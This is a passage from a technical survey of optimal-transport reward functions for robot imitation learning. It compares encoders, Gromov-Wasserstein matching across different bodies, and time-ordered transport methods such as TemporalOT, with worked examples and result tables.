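These failures don't rule out fixed encoders in general. The temporal method of Fu and colleagues also uses one, but it compares short windows of frames and forbids matches between distant moments. General encoders have also improved since 2023. *Dream2Reward* (2026), a reward model for robot manipulation, uses a frozen encoder built on DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision network. The encoder turns each frame into 262,144 numbers, more than the frame's 196,608 colour values. It discards very little, so a later step has to select the relevant information. *Dream2Reward* trains a second model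 on demonstrations to do the scoring, while a plain cosine cost on such features has no comparable step.

Freezing the encoder also helps a transport reward because an encoder that keeps training changes how sharp the matching is at a given $\varepsilon$ and makes stored rewards out of date. Zou and colleagues likewise kept their feature map fixed while the humanoid learned to walk.

### Encoders trained by behaviour cloning

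A policy that copies the expert's actions from images has to extract whatever those actions depend on. If the expert reaches left when the block is on the left, the network must encode the block's position, but it can ignore the colour of the wall. After behaviour cloning, the layers that process the image can serve as the encoder. *Teach a Robot to FISH* gets its encoder this way, and Tian and colleagues regard this step as the key to the method's success.

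The main drawback is that the demonstrations must include actions, which the transport reward itself does not need. The encoder is also trained only to learn features that predict those actions. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an encoder trained this way together with a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise. The encoder gets no information about reward or value. If the expert moves its hand straight up both when lifting the block and when retreating after a drop, the training does not force the encoder to separate the two situations, although one is a success and the other a failure.

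Behaviour cloning also trains the encoder only on situations the expert visited. An untrained arm mostly produces other situations, such as a block lying on its side, where the encoder's distances are extrapolations. This is a problem early in training, when the transport reward is mostly used to rank clumsy attempts.

### Features trained against the agent

Papagiannis and Li train the features during imitation, in a method called Sinkhorn Imitation Learning. Their encoder $f_w$, with weights $w$, takes a state and action together and returns a vector of 5, 10 or 30 numbers. Each round of training has five steps:

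1. Run the current policy and record complete trajectories.
2. Pair each trajectory with a randomly chosen demonstration. This keeps the amount of computation the same however many demonstrations there are.
3. For each pair, compute the cosine costs between encoded states and actions, find the plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, and read off the transport rewards.
4. Change $w$ by one gradient step that increases the average Sinkhorn distance between agent and expert.
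5. Update the policy on the rewards from step 3, using trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

The encoder thus places the agent far from the expert based on whatever features currently distinguish them. If the agent walks with a limp, features that reveal the limp increase the distance. Once the limp is gone, the encoder emphasizes other differences.

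Training the encoder to increase the distance can bring back the problem of a discriminator that is too good. The cosine cost is at most 2, and a sufficiently powerful encoder could reach that maximum by mapping all expert pairs to one direction and all agent pairs to the opposite one. Every agent state would then receive the same reward. Using a small network and taking only one gradient step per round make this less likely. The encoder can also learn irrelevant differences, such as flaws in the recording, because they increase the distance as well as relevant ones do.

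The method needs fresh data in every round because its rewards come from complete trajectories, and stored rewards go out of date as the encoder changes. Papagiannis and Li used about 50,000 interactions per round for 250 rounds, or 12.5 million in total, and more for the humanoid. Chang and colleagues later needed one million interactions, using a fixed cost and reusing old data.

The table gives returns on five simulated tasks as a percentage of the expert's. GAIL is generative adversarial imitation learning, and AIRL is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a related method that recovers a reward function from its discriminator. The last column comes from Papagiannis and Li's ablation, which uses a fixed cosine cost on the raw states and actions.

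| Task | Demonstrations | GAIL | AIRL | Sinkhorn Imitation Learning | Fixed cosine cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 100 | 100 | 101 | 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 16 | 95 | 99 | −35 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 100 | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| Ant | 2 | 68 | 103 | 98 | 29 |
| Humanoid | 8 | 20 | 62 | 71 | 7 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 8 | 70 | 101 | 8 |
| Humanoid | 32 | 99 | 30 | 89 | 5 |

Learned features clearly made Sinkhorn Imitation Learning work, but its advantage over the two adversarial methods is much less certain. AIRL does about as well on the four easier tasks, and the humanoid results vary in ways that more demonstrations cannot explain. The Sinkhorn figures are also the best from a search over six learning rates and three vector lengths.

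Papagiannis and Li also scored every method by its Sinkhorn distance to the demonstrations under the fixed cosine cost, and argued that this measures imitation more reliably than the return does. Their result for the humanoid with eight demonstrations counts against this, because behaviour cloning had the smallest distance of all the methods, 0.336, but earned only 23 per cent of the expert's return. A cost on raw coordinates can apparently assign a small distance to an agent that cannot walk like the expert.

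### Embeddings of where the agent is heading

Another way to get an encoder is to learn from ordinary, unlabelled trajectories how long it takes to get from one state to another. Bobrin, Buzun and colleagues (2024), in *Align Your Intents*, build a transport cost from such an encoder. Their method, AILOT, starts with a network called an intention-conditioned value function, which estimates minus the number of steps an agent needs to get from state $s$ to state $s_+$ while pursuing a goal $z$. The network has the form

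$$V(s, s_+, z) = \phi(s)^\top\, T(z)\, \psi(s_+)$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn states into vectors and $T(z)$ is a matrix that depends on the goal. Training uses neither rewards nor actions, only the order of states in the recorded trajectories. AILOT then keeps $\psi$ and discards the rest. Bobrin and colleagues found that the squared distance between two states' vectors grows almost in proportion to the number of steps between them in a trajectory. In the original coordinates it doesn't even rise consistently.

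The cost compares two moments at once, the present state and the state $k$ steps later:

$$C_{ij} = \|\psi(x_i) - \psi(y_j)\|^2 + \|\psi(x_{i+k}) - \psi(y_{j+k})\|^2$$

Suppose the squared distance equals the number of steps, and the expert is at position 5 in a corridor, walking right. An agent at position 5 walking left has a cost of 0 on the first term. With $k = 2$, the value Bobrin and colleagues use, the expert will be at 7 and the agent at 3, which is four steps apart, so the total cost is 4. An agent walking right from position 5 has a total cost of 0. Like the transitions of Chang and colleagues, the second term distinguishes agents that are at the same position but moving in different directions, but it uses states further ahead and measures the difference in steps.

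AILOT also drops the start of the demonstration if the agent begins further along. It finds the expert state with the lowest cost to the agent's first state and matches only from that state onward. An agent that starts halfway through a maze therefore isn't penalised for missing the first half.

Bobrin and colleagues tested AILOT on recorded data. They used its rewards to train a policy with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm designed for fixed datasets. They compared AILOT with *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, which uses a cosine cost on raw states. Each method had one demonstration. The table gives total scores.

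| Benchmark | True rewards | Transport on raw states | AILOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 692.4 | 685.6 | 732.8 |
| Ant in a maze (6 datasets) | 391.3 | 396.2 | 427.9 |
| Robot hand (8 datasets) | 118.1 | 122.2 | 162.2 |

AILOT's gains are uneven across tasks. In the mazes, more than half of the improvement over raw states comes from one large maze, where the score rose from 48.1 to 66.6, and it did worse than raw states on two of the six mazes. In the robot-hand tasks, nearly all the points come from twirling a pen. Every method scored below 10 on opening a door, hammering a nail and moving a ball.

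Two further tests examined the source of the gains. Adding the look-ahead term to the raw-state cost raised scores by at most 0.6 points on any of the six datasets tested, so looking ahead does not explain the improvement. The constants in the exponential that turns costs into rewards matter more. When Bobrin and colleagues reran six locomotion datasets with a different pair of constants, scores fell on all six, and AILOT beat the published raw-state scores on only two. The embedding probably helps, especially in large mazes, but part of the lead on locomotion depends on tuning.

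The method also needs many unlabelled trajectories of reasonable quality. Bobrin and colleagues expect it to perform poorly when an expert pursues several goals at once. It did worse than training on the true rewards in two robot-hand tasks, which they attribute to ambiguous human data.

### A learned space for a critic

The same type of value function can also free critic-based methods from the Euclidean distance that their gradient penalty imposes. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the penalty but gives the critic $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(s')$ for two successive states instead of the states themselves. The penalty then limits how quickly the critic's score can change with distance between these vectors, and that distance can be large for points on either side of a thin wall. The method uses $\phi$ where AILOT uses $\psi$, and it computes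 no transport plan.

Little data is enough to train the encoder. Yang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pairs of successive states from random movements, equal to 1 per cent of the number of interactions that followed, and then froze it. They compared several encoders within the same method, using a single demonstration without actions and five random seeds. Scores near 100 correspond roughly to expert performance.

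| Encoder | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 86 | 62 | 41 | 74 |
| Trained to recognise noisy copies of a state | 106 | 88 | 103 | 52 | 87 |
| Trained to recognise the next state | 111 | 46 | 107 | 85 | 87 |
| Value-function encoder | 109 | 90 | 107 | 91 | 99 |

The encoder trained to recognise the next state comes from Yan and colleagues, who proposed it for their reachability cost. The encoder makes little difference on Hopper, but every encoder outperforms raw states on Walker2d and Ant.

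The maze experiments give the clearest evidence that the geometry is responsible. From the usual starting positions in a medium-sized maze, the method scored 145 with the encoder and 118 without it. Yang and colleagues then added random noise to the starting state, so that the agent began in places the demonstration never covered. At a noise level of 0.2, the method still scored 143 with the encoder but fell to −17 without it. The same happened in a larger maze.

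However, adding the encoder does not improve every method. When Yang and colleagues added it to an earlier Wasserstein critic method, that method's average score fell from 90 to 53. Their theoretical argument also assumes that actions have nearly predictable results, and they found that strong noise on the actions cut the average score from 96 to 46.

### When progress is all the encoder measures

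Encoders based on steps or time can miss differences between frames at the same stage of a task. This is clearest in temporal cycle-consistency, a method that trains an encoder on videos of the same task. It takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar frame in a second video, and then finds the frame in the first video most similar to that one. Training adjusts the encoder so that this search returns to the original frame. As a result, frames at the same stage end up close together, whatever else differs between them.

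In the task of Tian and colleagues, the user wanted the arm to push two objects to the goal together. Suppose an encoder records only the average share of the distance that the two objects have covered. The expert moves both objects at once, through the states $(0, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1, 1)$, where each number is one object's share. The robot pushes one object all the way and then the other, through $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The encoder turns both trajectories into 0, 0.5 and 1. The Wasserstein distance between them is therefore zero, and the robot gets a perfect score even though it did not push the objects together.

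A cost on both positions would reflect the difference. The robot's middle state is 0.71 from the expert's, which gives a total transport cost of 0.24. The demonstration contained the necessary information, but the encoder discarded it before the matching began.

Real encoders are less extreme than this, but Tian and colleagues observed the same effect with a cycle-consistent encoder trained on 500 demonstrations. A robot that happened to push one object towards the goal earned reward because the scene looked more like the finished task. The success rate stayed at or below about 10 per cent. In a simpler two-dimensional world, they also tested rewards based on distance to the goal image in such an encoder's space. These rewards were high for a robot that moved an object towards the goal through a forbidden zone.

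The encoder worked well when the user cared only about progress. When Tian and colleagues removed the preference for moving objects together from their two-dimensional task, policies trained with the cycle-consistent reward reached about the same final success rate as those trained with their own method.

### Encoders trained on human comparisons

Their own method, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), asks a person which differences matter. The person ranks three videos by how well the robot did the task. The best video, $A$, becomes the reference point, and the encoder should place the second-best, $B$, closer to it than the worst, $C$. RAPL measures closeness by the transport cost $d$ between the encoded videos and models the probability of the person's answer as

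$$\Pr(B \text{ is closer to } A \text{ than } C \text{ is}) = \frac{e^{-d(A,B)}}{e^{-d(A,B)} + e^{-d(A,C)}}$$

Training adjusts the encoder to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If $d(A,B) = 0.2$ and $d(A,C) = 1.2$, the answer that $A$ is more similar to $B$ than to $C$ has probability 0.73. If the two costs are equal, the probability is 0.5, and training pushes the costs apart. Suppose $A$ and $B$ show objects moving together and $C$ shows them moving separately. The encoder can lower the loss only by representing something that distinguishes these cases, such as the gap between the objects. Colour doesn't distinguish them if it varies at random among the videos.

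RAPL starts from an ImageNet encoder and trains only a new final layer, which returns 32 numbers. It then freezes the encoder and computes the ordinary transport reward, comparing each attempt with whichever of ten demonstrations gives the lowest transport cost.

In the 2023 experiments, a simulated person ranked the videos by the true reward. For pushing two objects, this was the negative sum of the gap between the objects and the larger of their distances to the goal. With 150 ranked triplets, the arm succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, as often as with the true reward. With the other encoders and the same transport reward, it succeeded roughly 10 per cent of the time or less. The rank correlation with the true reward was 0.59, falling to 0.47 when the encoder scored a different robot arm from the one in its training videos.

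A harder version added cubes that the arm was supposed to leave alone and gave the objects irrelevant colours. The arm had to grasp one rectangular block and use it to push another. RAPL succeeded in about 65 per cent of trials, again close to the success rate with the true reward, and no other method got much above 10 per cent.

RAPL differs from the downloaded ImageNet network only in its encoder, so these results are strong evidence that the encoder was the bottleneck. They are weaker evidence about how well the best general encoder could do, because only RAPL's encoder learned from the user's rankings, and those rankings came from the same formula used to measure success.

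### Comparing RAPL with a direct reward model

The more common way to use human preferences, and the usual one in reinforcement learning from human feedback, is to train a network that maps an image directly to a reward, with no demonstrations or transport plan. Tian and colleagues gave such a model the same 150 triplets and, as in RAPL, trained only the final layer. The model was competitive in the two-dimensional world, but on the robot arm its reward had a correlation of 0.38 with the true reward, and the arm rarely succeeded. Doubling the triplets to 300 helped, but they report that RAPL still outperformed the model by 75 per cent.

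Maps of which parts of the image influenced each network suggest a reason. The direct model relied heavily on the robot arm and the background, which can correlate with reward by chance in a small dataset, while RAPL's encoder relied on the objects, the point of contact and the goal region.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because RAPL's reward also uses ten demonstrations and the direct model's does not. A few dozen preference comparisons may be enough to learn which features matter but not a complete scoring rule, with the demonstrations supplying the rest. The result gives designers who already have demonstrations a reason to use RAPL, but it doesn't show that transport makes better use of preferences alone.

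The follow-up by Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, reports how success on the first arm task depends on the number of triplets:

| Ranked triplets | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 70% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 25 | about 45% |

Even 25 triplets gave a far better encoder than any of the downloaded ones. Needing so few helps because human answers are slow to collect. In the follow-up's real-robot experiments, 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

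### Twenty rankings on a real robot

The follow-up also replaced the simulated person with a real one. The robot started with a diffusion policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task, which mixed good and bad behavior. The user wanted it to lift a cup by the handle without touching the inside, hold a bag of chips by the edge without crushing them, and pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl.

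For each task, the user provided 20 rankings to train the encoder. The transport reward then automatically ranked another 200 sets of attempts, and the robot's policy trained on those rankings through direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred actions more likely without reinforcement learning. The transport reward therefore only had to rank attempts, rather than guide an agent step by step.

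The user judged the final policies in 15 new arrangements of each task. The table gives the share of attempts that matched the user's wishes.

| Source of the rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings, used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward model, from 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
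| Direct reward model, from 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Transport with cycle-consistent encoder | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Transport with R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Transport with MVP | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 is one or two attempts, so RAPL and the 100 human rankings did about equally well on the cup and the chips. The direct model also caught up on the cup once it had 60 rankings. RAPL's lead over the downloaded encoders is larger and fairly consistent, although the cycle-consistent encoder came close on the chips.

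MVP did better here than in simulation and more than doubled the original score on the cup. Ranking whole attempts is easier than rewarding every step, because errors in individual matches can cancel out in the total. R3M made the robot worse with the fork and the chips, so training with a poor encoder can be worse than leaving the policy alone. A designer can check for this with little effort before training by ranking a few recorded attempts by transport cost and comparing the result with a person's ranking.

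## When expert and agent have different bodies or sensors

A cost function can compare the agent's state with the expert's only if both have the same form. A simulated pendulum is described by 3 numbers and a cart balancing a pole by 5, so the difference between their states is undefined. Cutting the longer list down to 3 would compare an angle in one machine with an unrelated quantity in the other. The same problem arises with a human hand and a two-fingered gripper, because no joint of the gripper corresponds to the ring finger.

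Camera images of the two hands have the same format, so the program can compute a cosine cost between them, but part of that cost comes from the visual difference between skin and metal. This part varies across pairs of frames, for example when a hand reaches towards the camera and fills the picture, and it can then determine which frames are matched. It wouldn't matter if it were the same for every pair, because adding a constant to the whole cost matrix leaves the best plan unchanged.

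### Comparing distances within each trajectory

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance needs no cost between the two spaces. It uses one distance $d_A$ between the agent's own states and another, $d_E$, between the expert's. The best plan matches states that are far apart in one trajectory to states that are equally far apart in the other:

$$\mathrm{GW}^2 = \min_P \sum_{i,i'} \sum_{j,j'} \bigl|d_A(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_E(y_j,y_{j'})\bigr|^2 \, P_{ij}\,P_{i'j'}$$

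The marginal constraints are the same as before. Each term covers a pair of matches, $x_i$ with $y_j$ and $x_{i'}$ with $y_{j'}$, and penalises them if the distance between $x_i$ and $x_{i'}$ differs from the distance between $y_j$ and $y_{j'}$.

Suppose the expert is a slider whose state is one number, and it moves through 0, 1 and 2. The agent is a fingertip with two coordinates, and it moves up through $(5,0)$, $(5,1)$ and $(5,2)$. Both trajectories have the same table of internal distances,

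$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so matching the states in order gives a total of zero. If the fingertip stalls at $(5,1)$ instead, two distances are wrong. Its first and last states are 1 apart instead of 2, and its last two states are 0 apart instead of 1. The sum counts each error twice, with weight $1/9$, so $\mathrm{GW}^2 = 4/9$, and no other plan does better.

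Finding the plan is harder than before. The plan appears twice in each term, so the problem is no longer a linear program and can have several local minima. For the robot arm's 100 images and the expert's 80, the sum has 64 million terms. If the differences are squared, the sum can be rearranged into matrix products that need only about 1.4 million multiplications.

### A reward from internal distances

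Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, turned this distance into a reward. Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein Imitation Learning, joins each state with its action and charges the agent for its own share of the total:

$$r_i = -\sum_{i'} \sum_{j,j'} \bigl|d_A(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_E(y_j,y_{j'})\bigr|^2 \, P_{ij}\,P_{i'j'}$$

For the stalled fingertip, matched in order, the rewards are $(-1/9, -1/9, -2/9)$. The first state loses reward, although the agent did nothing wrong there, because the last state is too close to it. Later mistakes therefore affect earlier rewards even when the matching stays the same. This doesn't happen with the standard transport reward.

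The guarantee for imitation with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance applies when the expert's and agent's environments have the same structure. It assumes one-to-one maps between their states and between their actions that preserve all distances, rewards, effects of actions and starting conditions. The learner doesn't need to know these maps. If the expert is optimal, a policy that minimises the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to it has the same internal distances as some optimal policy for the agent, but may not be optimal itself.

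Fickinger and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, using one demonstration for each and Euclidean distance for both expert and agent. The agent found an optimal route through a maze that was the mirror image of the expert's. A cart learned to swing up its pole from a pendulum's demonstration, although the two systems are not copies of each other. A two-legged walker learned to move like a cheetah from a demonstration of one running, but it moved forwards with some random seeds and backwards with others.

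### Mirror images and differences of scale

The backward walker is a consequence of the definition. If the fingertip in the example moves down through $(5,0)$, $(5,-1)$ and $(5,-2)$, its internal distances and reward are the same as when it moves up. Moving sideways or visiting the same points in reverse order also gives a perfect score. The mirrored maze avoided the problem only because its layout makes every policy with the right internal distances optimal.

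Fickinger and colleagues suggest running several seeds to find the right behaviour, but someone then has to recognise it. A little task reward can identify it instead. In a maze with a task reward only at the exit, their method with this added reward did about as well as an ordinary transport reward with a demonstration from the agent's own maze. Known pairs of corresponding states can also help. Zhu and colleagues describe a variant that uses them, called keypoint-guided transport. Suppose the designer declares that the slider's position 2 corresponds to the fingertip's position $(5,2)$. The slider's distances to position 2 are 2, 1 and 0. The rising fingertip's distances to $(5,2)$ are the same, while the falling fingertip's are 2, 3 and 4.

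$\mathrm{GW}^2$ also penalizes differences in scale. If a larger fingertip makes the same movement at twice the size, through heights 0, 2 and 4, then $\mathrm{GW}^2$ is $4/3$, three times the value for the stalled fingertip. Dividing each trajectory's distances by its largest distance would fix this, but an agent that traced the right pattern in a movement less than a millimetre across would then also score perfectly.

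The method did poorly in later tests. Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022), in *Learn what matters*, tested it on a simulated hopper, walker and cheetah. They found its results "highly stochastic" despite trying several settings, and agents trained with their own method consistently travelled further. They also found that it took too much computation to use more than one short demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues had reported computing times similar to those of ordinary transport, but only in the maze. The approach in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation* (2023) also beat the method by wide margins, including on tasks where one body was a pendulum and the other a cart and pole. That comparison is less direct, because the newer approach learned from images and had extra recordings of unskilled behaviour from both bodies.

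### Features that both bodies share

The alternative is to describe both trajectories with features that don't depend on the body, then use an ordinary cost function. *Co-Imitation* (2022), which adjusts the imitator's body as well as its behaviour, computes an exact Wasserstein distance between the positions of markers that both bodies share. Encoders trained on preferences can also provide shared features.

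Franzmeyer and colleagues select features automatically. For each coordinate of the expert's state, they measure how well its change over one step distinguishes real transitions from randomly paired states of the same demonstration. The torso's forward position scored highest, followed by its height. They keep the highest-scoring coordinates, learn a map from the agent's states to them, and train the agent adversarially. The hopper and walker covered about half the distance they cover when trained on the true reward, and the cheetah covered about 13 per cent.

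The number of features also determined how the agents moved. With three, the hopper and the cheetah lay down and pushed themselves along the floor. With six or more, they lifted their torsos and moved more like the demonstrator, but on average they didn't travel as far. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that the problem is under-defined, because a humanoid imitating a cheetah could either copy its gait and crawl or copy its direction and walk.

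### Rewarding the motion of the object

In manipulation, the natural shared feature is the object. Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards*, trained a robot hand with four fingers from a single video of a person doing the task. Their method, HuDOR, works as follows:

1. A headset records the person's fingertip positions while a camera films the scene.
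2. The robot replays the fingertip positions, which usually fails because its fingers are different.
3. A vision model finds the object from a text prompt such as "orange bread", and a tracker follows points on it through both videos.
4. At each time step, the program averages the points and measures how far the average has moved since the first frame. The reward is minus the difference between the robot's value and the person's.
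5. Reinforcement learning trains small corrections to the replayed movement, for up to an hour on the real robot.

This reward compares the two videos step by step, so it involves no transport plan. Guzey and colleagues also trained the same robot on two transport rewards, one computed from encoded images and one from the tracked points. The table gives successes in ten trials, or how far the hand slid a sheet of paper.

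| Reward | Picking up bread | Opening a music box | Sliding paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object motion, step by step | 8 | 6 | 17.3 cm |
| Transport on encoded images | 6 | 1 | 16.1 cm |
| Transport on tracked points | 6 | 2 | 16.5 cm |

The methods differ clearly only on the music box task. The camera had to be close to the box, so the difference between human and robot hands dominated the images. Guzey and colleagues attribute the failure of the tracked points to how they were numbered, since point 7 may be on the lid in one video and on the base in the other. Averaging the points avoids this problem. They did not try a transport plan on the averaged motion, so the result supports the choice of feature but provides little evidence about the matching method.

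Learning from trial and error clearly helped, since behaviour cloning with 30 demonstrations picked up the bread only three times in ten and never opened the box. But precision remained difficult. When Guzey and colleagues moved the objects around a larger area, the hand held the bread firmly in 15 of 20 trials but opened the box and steadied its lid in only 7 of 18.

Until the object moves, a reward based only on its motion gives the same score to a hand that is about to grasp it and one that is reaching the wrong way. This is one reason to start from the person's own movement. *DexDuet* (2026), a method for two-handed tasks, adds rewards for pointing the palm and fingers the same way relative to the object as the person did, and for touching it with the corresponding parts of the hand. If the robot has fewer fingers than the person, only the matched ones count.

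Other recent work uses more detailed object motion or learns it from larger datasets. *GenFlowRL* (2025) computes its reward from the flow of points on the object. In a test on a real arm, with five human demonstrations for each of four tasks, this reward rose steadily as the arm replayed movements aligned with the expert's. The test does not show that the reward can teach the arm from poor attempts. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) trains a model on human data to predict where the object should go next and rewards the robot for following the prediction. The resulting skills worked on different robot hands.

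### Matching human clips to robot clips

Optimal transport can also match human and robot videos without supplying a reward. In *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution*, Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2024) wanted a robot to watch one human video of several kitchen tasks and then do them. Training such a policy normally requires paired videos of a person and a robot doing the same thing. Their method, RHyME, creates these pairs by cutting each robot video into short clips, finding the human clip with the lowest transport cost to each one, and joining these human clips into an imagined demonstration. Supervised learning then trains the policy to produce the robot's recorded actions from either the robot video or the imagined demonstration.

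The cost is the cosine distance between encoded frames, and the Sinkhorn algorithm computes the transport plan. Matching whole clips helps when a person does two things at once and the robot does them one after the other. Suppose the encoder represents moving a kettle as $(1,0)$ and switching on a light as $(0,1)$. A person who does both together produces frames halfway between, each at a cost of 0.293 from either robot frame, so the transport cost is 0.293. A clip of a person who only moves the kettle matches half of the robot's clip perfectly and the other half at a cost of 1, for a total of 0.5. The correct clip therefore has the lower transport cost, even though none of its frames closely resembles any of the robot's.

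In a simulation where the demonstrator worked on two tasks at once, RHyME completed 53 per cent of the demonstrated tasks. XSkill, an earlier method that trains only on robot videos and relies on human videos having vectors similar to theirs, completed 1 per cent. RHyME also did better with optimal transport than with a cycle-consistency measure.

On a real robot arm, with human videos that combined tasks in new ways, RHyME attempted 83 per cent of the tasks and completed 67 per cent, compared with 50 and 33 per cent for XSkill. There were ten videos of three tasks each, so RHyME completed ten more tasks than XSkill. Nine of those ten came from flipping the light switch, which RHyME did in 9 of 10 attempts and XSkill never tried.

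More recent work has used transport to train the encoder itself. *EgoBridge* (2025) adds a transport loss to behaviour cloning to make the features of human and robot data more similar. *AtomEgo* (2026) tried a similar loss with the Sinkhorn algorithm and found that the loss did not improve robot control. In situations unlike the training data, it caused the largest drop in performance of the variants compared.

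### What each approach has to assume

Gromov-Wasserstein matching assumes that distances mean the same thing for the expert and the agent and use comparable units, and that something outside the demonstration rules out mirror images. If the two bodies are too different, no translation between them is accurate. For encodings that preserve distances, *TERRA* (2026) shows that the translation's error is at least half the Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy. The distances in *TERRA* depend on the reward as well as on what happens after each action, so an imitation learner without a reward cannot compute this bound directly. Even a low value would not guarantee a good translation.

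Using shared features requires knowing what matters in the task and being able to measure it the same way for both bodies. HuDOR requires the person to be filmed in the robot's own scene, which excludes most internet videos. RHyME requires every individual task to appear in both the human and robot data, and the robot data must also show transitions between tasks.

Sharing features between a human and a robot is riskier for a policy than for a reward. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) points out that if an encoder keeps only the object's state, a shared policy network must output the same action for both whenever the object is in the same state. This fails when people and robots move very differently. A reward based on the object lets the robot find its own movements, provided its body can move the object as the person did.

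## Putting time order back into the match

A transport reward computed from single states ignores their order, as in the earlier example of an expert that moves along a line through positions 0, 1 and 2 and an agent that visits them in reverse. With the agent's states as rows, in the order 2, 1, 0, the cost matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The perfect matches lie on the diagonal from top right to bottom left, so the unregularised transport cost is 0 and the agent gets the highest possible reward at every step, even though it does the task backwards. Pairing each agent state with the expert state at the same step gives a cost of $(2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 4/3$.

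The time steps number the rows and columns of the cost matrix, but the transport problem does not use them. If the agent visits the same states in a different order, the rows of the cost matrix and the best plan change order in the same way, and each state keeps its reward. Zhu and colleagues call this treating a trajectory as a "bag of states". Entropy regularisation does not help, because a plan's entropy does not depend on the order of its rows.

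The environment rules out some of these reorderings. An episode usually starts where the demonstration started, so an agent can rarely play the whole demonstration in reverse. But Fu and colleagues give an example of a reordering that is still possible. The expert stays in one state for two steps and then moves to a second, while the agent moves to the second state and comes back. For instance, the expert might wait in front of a closed door and then open it, while the agent opens the door and closes it again. Both trajectories contain two images of a closed door and one of an open door, so they earn the same total reward.

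Comparing the trajectories step by step would enforce the order, but an agent that paused once at the start would stay a step behind and lose reward for the rest of the episode. A practical reward has to enforce the order while tolerating some difference in timing.

### Short windows and a band

TemporalOT, the method of Fu and colleagues, changes both the cost function and the set of valid plans. Its cost compares short runs of successive frames instead of single frames:

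$$\hat c(x_i, y_j) = \frac{1}{k_c}\sum_{h=0}^{k_c - 1} c(x_{i+h},\, y_{j+h})$$

Windows that run past the end of a trajectory repeat its last frame. With $k_c = 2$, the reversed agent's windows are (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the expert's are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). The agent's first window still matches the expert's last one best, but at a cost of 0.5 instead of 0, and the lowest total cost rises from 0 to 0.67. Like transitions, windows enforce order only locally, so an agent that does two long parts of a task in the wrong order loses reward only near where the parts join.

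The second change deals with such distant matches. TemporalOT allows agent state $i$ to send weight to expert state $j$ only if

$$|i - j| \le k_m$$

The allowed entries form a band along the main diagonal of the plan. With $k_m = 1$ and the original single-frame cost, the band excludes the two corner matches that gave the reversed agent its perfect score. All the remaining plans have a cost of 4/3, the same as the step-by-step comparison. With $k_m = 2$, the band covers the whole matrix and the cost returns to 0.

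The only change to the Sinkhorn algorithm is to set $K_{ij}$ to 0 outside the band, which is equivalent to an infinite cost. Those entries stay at 0 through every rescaling. Setting the costs themselves to 0 would instead favor matches between distant time steps.

The band assumes that both trajectories have the same length and roughly the same pace. If the robot arm's trajectory has 100 images and the expert's has 80, a band of $k_m = 10$ leaves the arm's last ten images with no expert image they can match, so no valid plan exists. Stretching the band along the longer trajectory solves this if the agent is slower by a constant factor, but not if the difference in pace varies during the task.

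### TemporalOT's original results

Fu and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on nine tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does jobs such as opening a door or pushing a bottle with a stick. The learner had two video demonstrations per task and no task reward. The goal position changed in every episode. A frozen ImageNet encoder supplied the features for the cosine cost, with $k_c = 3$ and $k_m = 10$. Tasks lasted 125 or 175 steps. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five random seeds. The sparse task reward is 1 when the task is solved and 0 otherwise.

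| Task | Sparse task reward | Plain transport, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Plain transport, $\gamma = 0.9$ | TemporalOT, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.6 | 94.4 |
| Button-press | 14.0 | 88.8 | 85.2 | 92.4 |
| Door-lock | 86.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 33.4 |
| Door-open | 0.0 | 46.2 | 30.2 | 78.4 |
| Hand-insert | 0.8 | 29.0 | 11.2 | 36.8 |
| Lever-pull | 0.0 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 53.6 |
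| Push | 1.0 | 14.2 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Stick-push | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 97.6 |
| Window-open | 85.6 | 54.0 | 22.4 | 55.2 |
| Average | 20.8 | 27.8 | 35.5 | 61.1 |

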